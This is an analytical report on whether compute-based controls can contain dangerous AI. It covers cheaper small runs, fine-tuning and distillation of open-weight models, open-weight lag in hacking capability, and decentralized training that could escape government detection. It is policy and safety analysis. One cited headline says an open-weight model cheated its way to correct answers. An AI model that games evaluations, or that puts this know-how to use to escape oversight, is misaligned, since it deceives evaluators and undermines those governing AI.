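A public contest provides an unusually detailed record of progress in small runs. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2, and training ends when its loss on a set of web pages reaches 3.28. The training time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to less than a minute and a half in April 2026, over 82 successive records. That is a 33-fold improvement in 23 months, or

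$$33^{12/23} \approx 6.2$$

times a year. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, the fastest run takes less than 3 × 10^17 FLOP, so contestants achieved this without any large training runs.

Training in the contest became about 14 times faster by January 2025, but only another 2.3 times faster over the next 15 months, or about twofold a year. METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by where the main idea came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work 3.0 times, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6 times. The contest started from a GPT-2-style model, so contestants could apply years of published improvements within a few months.

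Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* therefore spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 came out, and gets about 1.6-fold a year with the data and model size held fixed. The sixfold and 1.6-fold rates describe almost the same improvement over different periods. The lower rate is a better guide to how fast small runs become cheaper once developers have used up the backlog of known ideas. Nearly all of the gain came from using fewer operations, with only about 1.1-fold from getting more speed out of the chips, so the gain would also reduce the compute counted toward a threshold.

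The scaling experiments imply nearly the same rate, 1.58-fold a year from 2012 to 2023 for runs of 10^18 FLOP. Gundlach calls the match suspiciously close. But for 2019 to 2023, which both estimates cover, the experiments predict a 2.9-fold total gain and the speedrun implies 6.8-fold. He suspects that the experiments missed some real improvements and that some of the speedrun's tricks don't work elsewhere.

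The contest rewards reaching a set loss on one dataset with one size of model. Contestants can tune their settings to that specific target, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the methods are unlikely to work in larger models. But Muon, an optimizer invented for the third record, has since been used in training large Chinese models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Gundlach also reports only slightly smaller gains on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times the contest size.

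The speedrun is therefore reasonable evidence that small runs come to need less compute without help from scale, though the improvement is slower than the usual threefold rate. It provides little evidence about how fast the compute needed for any particular skill falls, since a model can get better at predicting web pages without getting much better at chemistry or programming.

### Better data

The speedrun's rules also exclude improvements in training data, which may be the largest source of progress. In an August 2025 blog post, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that much of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes most of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks used to test models. Meta trained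 Llama 2 on lightly filtered web pages, while Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on huge numbers of artificial exercises in mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

Millidge compares this to an exam taken by one child raised in the jungle and another whose parents have drilled them for it since birth. The drilled child scores much higher without being more able. Similarly, he expects Llama 2 to know more than Qwen3 about obscure internet forums from 2008, a subject nobody tests.

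He bases this on experience in the field and offers no measurements. He suggests training a 2022 design and a 2025 design with equal compute, each once on 2022 data and once on 2025 data. Comparing the four models would settle much of the question.

The available measurements suggest a smaller effect, at least for general language ability. Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with less than a third of the roughly 100 billion tokens he believes OpenAI used, and the smallest GPT-2 with less than a tenth. But OpenAI had gone through its limited data many times, which teaches a model less than fresh text does. Gundlach estimates that better data alone brought a two- to fourfold gain over the period, and concludes that using data well mattered as much. He finds Millidge's view more convincing for specialized tests, such as those in advanced mathematics.

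Many dangerous abilities are specialized too, so averages over general web text may understate how much the right data could reduce the compute needed to train them. A small developer benefits only if it can get that data, and much of it is private. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data to leading developers, each earn around $1 billion a year. But once someone publishes a good dataset, using it doesn't require many chips.

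### How much compute it takes to find improvements

Small training runs may benefit from better methods, but finding those methods may take a lot of hardware. If it does, a limit on chips would also slow the decline in training costs.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI cataloged 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated how many operations and how much hardware the original researchers had used to develop each one. By his estimates, they could still have developed about half of the innovations under either of two strict limits: a cap on total operations equal to GPT-2's training compute, or a cap on hardware equal to eight H100s. GPT-2's training took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, by one of Epoch AI's estimates.

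The transformer, the improvement that gains most from scale, took only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP to discover, on one machine with eight chips from 2016. Its advantage was obvious even in the tiny models that Gundlach and colleagues trained. A quarter of the innovations in the catalog took almost no operations, because they only rearrange the same calculations to run faster. Some of these still required a lot of hardware. Testing one method for dividing a model's memory among chips required the computing power of about 50 H100s, though only briefly.

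The estimates count only published experiments. They leave out failed attempts and later work confirming that a method also helps in large models, so the real totals were higher. But the original researchers had no strict limit on computing power and would have used their chips more carefully under one. The catalog also omits post-training and the secret methods of closed developers.

Barnett also found that the operations used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that used almost none. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. The growth could mean that researchers are running out of ideas that need little compute, or that they use more chips when they have more.

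Leading companies act as though experiments matter a great deal. OpenAI, for example, used only a small part of its 2024 research compute for final training runs. One reason may be that it is hard to judge from a small model how well a method will work in a large one. According to Forethought, scale-dependent improvements are also easier to notice in larger experiments, because their advantage over older methods is greater there.

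METR (2026) interviewed two of the speedrun's most successful contestants, who had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records combined. One said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR estimates that the 82 records took about 1,650 hours of human work, worth around $250,000, not counting the published research that contestants drew on. Finding improvements costs the least on tasks like this one, where a complete test takes less than two minutes.

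### AI agents as researchers

If ideas are the main constraint, AI systems that can do research might remove it. METR tested this by having six AI agents try to improve on the speedrun's 78th record. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100s for experiments.

The apparent speedups from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, roughly what one or two typical human contributions achieve. The contest's maintainer praised one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way to load data, but called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs".

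METR summarizes such results with an "expenditure horizon", the budget below which the agent achieves more than humans would for the same money. If a 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labor, the horizon is about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. If it costs $1,000, both horizons fall below $200.

METR's test is already dated. It left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, and developers have released stronger models since.

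A newer test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), gives a much more favorable result. It set eight unpublished research tasks, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The AI system being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. At least two human experts worked on each task under the same conditions, with the same coding agent. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best expert attempts (95% range 1.15 to 4.4), so it typically reached a given score in less than half the chip time. Each of its attempts cost about $280, compared with $9,100 for an expert's.

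The best models' efficiency on this measure has doubled every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of the compute used, has doubled only about every 15 months. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new component in any of the 540 AI solutions they examined, or in the experts' solutions. Most of the better solutions combined published methods. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the two models they tried became about half as efficient. Real research often lacks a clear score, so the main result probably overstates how well AI systems would do at it.

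Each attempt had a budget of 40 hours on one H100. At 40% of peak speed, that is about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, slightly more than Barnett's estimate for developing the transformer. A small developer could therefore use such agents to make more efficient use of a few chips. A leading company would probably benefit more, because it can run thousands of agents at once and test their ideas in much larger models. But everyone else could use the discoveries it published.

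AI research could speed up further if better models find better algorithms, which in turn produce better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) examines whether this loop is already strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. In the paper's model, the loop is strong enough if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper estimates that the actual increase is about 9% and concludes that progress isn't yet self-sustaining, though the effect appears to be growing.

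Scale dependence could weaken the loop, because a company with a fixed stock of chips would miss the gains that come from larger runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson argues that this would slow progress only slightly. He accepts that researchers overstate a method's benefit if they discover it in a small run and measure it years later in one a thousand times larger. But he thinks AI companies compare models released only months apart, with a modest increase in compute between them. In his hypothetical example, a company that triples its compute measures a gain of about 3.3-fold from new algorithms, compared with 2.5-fold if its compute had stayed the same.

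The transformer's measured slope supports Davidson on this point. Tripling the compute raises the transformer's advantage over the LSTM only about 1.5-fold, and few other improvements depend on scale as strongly. However, Davidson's argument concerns companies that already have enormous amounts of compute and stop adding to it. Their training runs use far more than three times the compute of a small developer's. With the transformer's slope, an improvement that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 100 in a run of 10^26 FLOP would cut it by a factor of a little less than three in a run of 10^22 FLOP.

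## Building on models that already exist

Developers can start from an existing model instead of random parameters. Many companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and someone who wants a particular ability can train one of these models further. Most of what the model can do comes from the original training run, so the additional training may take only a few chips.

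### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples that show the desired behavior. Each training step works as before. By the 6*ND* rule, and with the number of parameters unchanged, fine-tuning takes this share of the original compute:

$$\frac{C_{\text{fine-tuning}}}{C_{\text{original}}} = \frac{D_{\text{fine-tuning}}}{D_{\text{original}}}.$$

A model that learned from 41 trillion tokens and then trains on another 100 million uses 0.00024% of its original compute.

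In early 2025, researchers from Stanford, the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and Contextual AI fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 problems with worked reasoning and reported that training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. In scores collected by Epoch AI, the fine-tuned model, s1-32B, answered 60% of the questions in the GPQA Diamond science test correctly, compared with 47% for the original model.

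Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B for 26 minutes on 16 H100s, at 40% of peak speed, takes about 10^19 FLOP, which costs $10 at Grok 4's price per FLOP. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that recent open-weight models were trained on about 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends. If that holds for Qwen2.5-32B, its original training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the fine-tuning added 0.0004% to that.

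A thousand examples can't teach a model much science. Qwen2.5-32B most likely already had the knowledge and learned to reason at greater length before answering. Fine-tuning can be this brief only when the original training has supplied the underlying skill. If a developer had kept some branch of biology out of the training data, teaching it to the model would take many more than a thousand examples.

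Memory requirements don't shrink in the same way. Updating every parameter of a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 512 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, which requires seven H100s. Methods such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leave the original parameters fixed and train a small set of additional ones. That removes most of the gradients and optimizer data, so a model of this size can nearly fit on one H100.

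### Distillation

In its original form, distillation trains a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next word. These probabilities carry more information than the single correct word. The best-known early case is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% of the compute used to train BERT, according to Epoch AI. Training DistilBERT still required BERT, so the two together took 103% of BERT's training compute.

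Developers now more often have the teacher write text and train the student on it, which works even if they can't see the teacher's probabilities. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho compares the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with smaller Qwen models trained on its outputs:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
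| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Ho writes that about 4 billion tokens are enough for this. Training the largest student on them takes roughly 8 × 10^20 FLOP, and generating them with R1 takes another 3 × 10^20. The total is less than 0.03% of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1's training. Eight H100s could train the student in about three days.

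The scores also show distillation's limits. The smallest student keeps most of R1's ability on MATH but loses more than half of it on the harder AIME problems. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their developers had in mind but worse on other tasks, particularly recalling facts.

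Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. One piece of evidence is that Olmo 3, trained with a method that included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Ho expects much larger savings for a narrow ability. On MATH, the Qwen students appear to save several orders of magnitude. The narrow savings are more worrying here, because a person who wants help with a weapon doesn't need the model to be good at anything else.

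### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model doesn't need a teacher that knows the answer, so it can become better than any existing model. However, the developer needs computing power for every attempt, including the failures.

Suppose a developer gives a 32-billion-parameter model 10,000 problems and lets it make 64 attempts at each, with 10,000 tokens per attempt. Writing a token takes about 2*N* operations and learning from it 6*N*, so the total is

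$$8 \times 3.2\times10^{10} \times 6.4\times10^{9} \approx 1.6\times10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

That is under 0.1% of the estimated original run. But developers can keep adding reinforcement learning for as long as more practice helps, and the leading companies now spend much more on it than they did at first.

In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) announced GLM-5.3, which it made by giving an existing model more practice. GLM-5.3 has the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2, which came out two months earlier. "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3," Z.ai wrote, as Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports. Z.ai said it had added more practice environments, more varied tasks and more compute, but didn't say how much compute.

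The extra training brought new hacking abilities. Anthropic tested both models on 100 tasks that involve taking control of a running program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of them and GLM-5.2 on none, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The base model was already public by then, so another developer with good practice tasks could have tried the same training.

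Good practice tasks and the software to run them at scale are hard to get, though. Interconnects argues that a developer can't get either by distilling American models, and that distillation isn't the major reason Chinese developers keep up. According to Interconnects, the largest factor is probably how quickly those developers release finished models. Ho gives distillation more weight, but he agrees that it can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning. If Interconnects is right about distillation, open-weight models wouldn't be delayed by much even if American companies stopped others from training on their models' outputs.

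### Who still needs the cluster

The assumption that training dangerous models requires specialized hardware can mean two things here. It can mean that at least one training run behind a dangerous model, including those for any earlier model it builds on, must use a large cluster. It can also mean that the person who produces the dangerous version needs such a cluster.

| Step | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the original run | H100-days at 40% of peak |
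|---|---|---|---|
| Training DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | – | 116,000 |
| Training Qwen2.5-32B (estimate) | 2.5 × 10^24 | – | 71,000 |
| Fine-tuning it into s1-32B | 10^19 | 0.0004% | 0.3 |
| Training it on R1's outputs | 8 × 10^20 | 0.03% | 22 |
| Reinforcement learning (the example above) | 1.6 × 10^21 | 0.07% | 47 |

The assumption holds for the original runs, since finishing R1 in 100 days would take more than a thousand H100s. But one computer with eight H100s could do any of the three later steps in about a week, so the assumption fails for them. Each of these steps also uses less than 10^22 FLOP, the lowest limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

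Monitoring large clusters can therefore work on the first developer, but only before it publishes the parameters. Once a model is public, nobody can recall it, and anyone can fine-tune it years later with better methods, so a model that is harmless in 2026 may no longer be harmless in 2029.

So far, the original developers have been well-funded companies with AI chips. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, though OpenAI and Google have released some. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24. Those runs would take about 1,700 and 1,200 H100s, respectively, for 100 days, and both are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same on Epoch AI's capability index as Grok 4, which came out half a year earlier and used an estimated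 86 times as much training compute.

These totals cover a model's own training but leave out experiments and the training of any teacher model it learned from. Ho notes that Z.ai and its competitor MiniMax both use more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Even so, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined.

No one is publicly known to have trained a leading open-weight model on gaming cards, although developers seldom say which chips they used. DeepSeek reported training V3, the base of R1, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. Other AI chips may have reached China illegally. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with more than $3 billion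 of smuggled chips.

### How far open-weight models trail

The gap between closed and open-weight models determines how long a new ability stays behind a company's controls. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this gap as slightly wider than the roughly three months Epoch AI estimated in October 2025.

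For hacking, the estimates run from four months to a year:

| Who measured | When | Lag in cyber capability |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2025, several models | 6–10 months |
| Lyptus Research | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic (judgment, China only) | May 2026 | 6–12 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

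The institute, known as AISI, published its figures in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The Lyptus estimate appears in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, and Amodei's in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

By Epoch AI's numbers, open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in overall ability. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found the reverse for GLM-5.2, released in June. It judged the model similar to GPT-5.2, from December, in overall ability and to Claude Opus 4.6, from February, in hacking. The difference between the overall lag and the hacking lag is probably too small for these tests to measure reliably.

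All these figures compare release dates, so they may understate how far open-weight developers are behind in know-how. Interconnects estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months and very likely have much better models internally. For planning defenses, the release date is still the right one to count from, because that is when outsiders get the model.

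The lag is longer for models that fit on a gaming card. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, then under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. One of them, EXAONE 4.0 32B from the Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The estimate is also more than a year old.

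No one trained those models on a gaming card. Their developers included Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, OpenAI and the French company Mistral.

### Running a model takes much less hardware

Running a model takes 2 bytes of memory per parameter or fewer, compared with 16 for training. Users often compress each parameter to 8 or even 4 bits, though this lowers the model's quality somewhat. At 4 bits, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, half of an RTX 5090's memory. Training all its parameters would take the memory of 16 such cards.

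The strongest open-weight models are too large for a home computer. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, which at 8 bits each fill the memory of ten H100s or three Rubins. Training it would take 150 H100s for memory alone, and far more to finish in a reasonable time. GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At 4 bits each, they take up 160 gigabytes, which would fill two H100s and leave no space for the model's working data. Either version would run on fewer than 16 H100s, the number that the treaty proposal would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility.

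A user can also get more out of a finished model by letting it do more work. It can reason for longer before it answers, or, as an agent, continue through more steps of a task. It can also try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With a 5% success rate, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. This helps only if the user can tell which attempt worked. In hacking that is often easy, because the attacker either gains control of the program or doesn't. But a flawed laboratory protocol may look as convincing as a correct one until someone tries it.

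Lyptus Research measured how the token budget affects performance on hacking tasks. With 2 million tokens per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours, measured in human working time. With 10 million tokens and the same parameters, it reached 10.5 hours. Tests with a small budget can therefore understate what a user could do with a larger one.

Running a model with R1's 37 billion active parameters for 100 million tokens, the limit AISI set for its longest tests, takes about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, or 0.0002% of R1's training compute. In practice the run takes more chip time than this implies, because chips work well below their peak when generating one token at a time and agents have to reprocess the earlier steps of the task. But it still fits on a single server, which the user can rent. AISI estimated that a run of this length cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2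 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

More inference can't replace all training. On "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled, no matter how much more inference it used. Large-scale misuse also needs more hardware than a single attack. Running ten thousand agents at once takes many servers, which are easier to notice than one.

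### Hacking as a worked case

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to complete one of AISI's end-to-end attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI then built harder networks. It spent five months working on the hardest, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and did not deliberately add a way in. AISI expected no public model to get through it in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

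AISI published results from its hardened cyber range on 1 December. GPT-6 Astra took over the target systems in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and one of Windows' main protections for passwords was disabled. A mistake in a router's settings also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they had no passwords. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization.

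SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) dates the release of GPT-6 Astra to 3 September. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, AISI's figure, one of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months would put it in March or April, and Amodei's range extends to September. Diario TI reports that Haigh also expects the capability to reach open-weight models during 2027.

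For Mythos Preview, the same method gives a range of August to November 2026, four to seven months after April. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and held back its parameters for two weeks because of its hacking ability. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On that test, the forecast would have been right, with GLM-5.3 arriving near the early end of the range.

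The evidence from longer attacks is less alarming. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios, each with several dependent stages, and the model completed three of the scenarios at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but that the company had seen closed models begin the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That comparison puts open-weight models about eight months behind closed ones. Zero Energy resembles Irregular's scenarios more than it resembles ExploitBench, so the later dates in the forecast seem more likely.

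The forecast assumes that the past lag will continue, and it may not. AISI says its July result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that began with Mythos Preview. Ho thinks American companies' lead in computing power could widen in the near term, and they could also keep their best models away from anyone who might distill them. A single company's decision can also affect the lag, which covers only models that developers choose to publish. Alibaba and Meta have both moved toward closed releases at times. AISI's tests covered only hacking, so the results can't be used to estimate when an open-weight model will be dangerous in biology.

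A short lag also doesn't mean that small groups can train such models. The first open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra will probably come from a company with at least a thousand AI chips. If that company is delayed by a few months, everyone else will have to wait a few months longer to run the model on a rented server.

The evidence on how much harm follows is mixed. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. But RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* noted in September that most documented criminal use of AI had involved closed models. Epoch AI also polled American adults in June and September and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident.

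## Training over ordinary internet connections

People without a cluster of AI chips could connect many computers over the internet and train one model on all of them. If this worked at large scale on ordinary graphics cards, training a dangerous model would no longer require AI chips.

### Why slow links stall training

Ordinary data parallelism requires all participants to exchange gradients at every training step. Home connections typically upload about 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). An H100's fastest link carries 120,000 times as much.

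Epoch AI calculated what this would mean for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Each gradient takes up 32 bits, and about two numbers per parameter have to cross each participant's link. One exchange therefore takes

$$\frac{2\times 671\times10^{9}\times 32}{60\times10^{6}} \approx 716{,}000\ \text{seconds},$$

or about eight days. DeepSeek-V3's training had roughly 235,000 steps, so it would have taken over 5,000 years.

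Volunteers' computers also join and leave during training. Standard training software fixes the list of participants at the start and stops if one of them disappears. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that failures happen even in data centers, where the largest Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A data center can replace the broken chip and resume from the last saved copy. A network that loses a participant every few minutes would make little progress between restarts.

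### DiLoCo

The best-known solution is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, a way of training a shared model on data that stays on people's own devices. DiLoCo works in rounds:

1. All participants start with the same parameters, *θ*.
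2. Each participant trains its own copy on different data for *H* steps without contacting the others.
3. Each participant calculates how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
4. The participants exchange these changes and average them.
5. A second optimizer uses the average to update the shared model, and the next round starts from the result.

If *R* participants end a round with parameters *θ*₁ to *θ*_R, the simplest form of the update is

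$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(\theta-\theta_r\right),$$

where *α* sets the size of the step. With *α* = 1, the new model is just the average of all the copies.

The exchanges are as large as before but happen only every *H* steps. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which a training step takes 4 seconds and an exchange takes 60. If the participants exchange gradients after every step, their chips work only 6.25% of the time. If they exchange every 500 steps, the chips work for about 33 minutes between exchanges, or 97% of the time.

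This saving reduces the quality of training, because the copies drift apart during a round and the average of their changes is a poorer guide to improving the model than a gradient computed jointly at every step. DiLoCo's developers found only a small loss of quality with 500 local steps. The loss also grows with the number of participants. Going from one to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, and Epoch AI extrapolates that a network of 10,000 would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster. That extrapolation goes far beyond the handful of participants on which the trend was measured. Kryś and colleagues cite evidence that the method works better for larger models and sometimes beats ordinary training.

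Later versions mostly try to reduce waiting. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in parts while training continues. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies agree only approximately, so participants wait less for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) shows that Google is still developing the approach. Large companies can use it, for example, to cope with hardware failures and get more work out of older chips.

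### Sending less and splitting the model

Even with 500 local steps per round, the exchanges in the DeepSeek-V3 example would take more than ten years, so developers also compress what they send. They can round each number to fewer bits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round. Small changes in the same direction add up over several rounds until they are large enough to send.

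The training of Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, combined the two methods. Participants sent less than 2% of the changes and rounded each to 2 bits. They also had to send the position of each change, but the messages were still over 146 times smaller, according to Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*. Because participants exchanged changes only every 30 steps, total traffic fell by a factor of about 4,400. The same reduction would cut the communication time in the DeepSeek-V3 example from over 5,000 years to a little over one year.

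DiLoCo and compression don't reduce the memory each participant needs, because everyone still trains a full copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model takes up 1.15 terabytes, as much as 36 RTX 5090 gaming cards can hold. Covenant-72B's participants therefore each needed at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 AI chips with fast links between them, and only the connections between participants ran over the internet.

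Gaming cards need a different approach, pipeline parallelism over the internet, in which each machine holds only a few layers. Each machine has to send its output to the next one for every piece of text, and these transfers are slow. In Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, a passage of 4,096 tokens would produce 671 megabits of data at each handover. Sending that at 200 megabits per second would take more than 3 seconds, while a typical machine processed the passage in about 0.28 seconds.

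Pluralis Research, the startup behind the model, restricted its design so that each machine could send the next one everything it needed in a much shorter list of numbers. This made the data about 100 times smaller and cut the typical wait for it to 0.14 seconds, short enough for a machine to receive one passage while processing another.

Larger models should make this easier. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data that crosses each link but quadruples the arithmetic on each machine, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data. But a larger model may also need more machines in the chain, and each one adds a delay.

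Reinforcement learning is even better suited to slow connections. Contributors can use the model to generate attempts at problems and send back only the text and its scores, while a few well-connected machines update the parameters. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the original model, though they say decentralized training may not be the reason.

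### One company or many volunteers

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralized training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, a single organization coordinates chips at several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5. In decentralized training, different people contribute the machines and no central organization is in charge.

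A company that links its own data centers can use dedicated fiber instead of ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Each link would carry about 100 million times as much data as a home connection, enough to exchange gradients at every step, as training normally does. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. With this approach, a company may not need to find 10 gigawatts of power in one place, but it would need as many AI chips as for a run at a single site.

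Only decentralized training can remove the need for AI chips in data centers, and only if the contributors use consumer hardware. Covenant-72B's training was decentralized, but its contributors did not use consumer hardware. Kryś and colleagues warn that both kinds of training could make large runs harder for governments to detect.

### The public runs

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware in use at one time | Factor below 10^25 FLOP | Factor below GPT-6 Astra (10^27) |
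|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups | 170 | 17,000 |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 groups of at least 8 B200s | 21 | 2,100 |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | About 60 contributors' machines and 44 of Pluralis's own | 390 | 39,000 |

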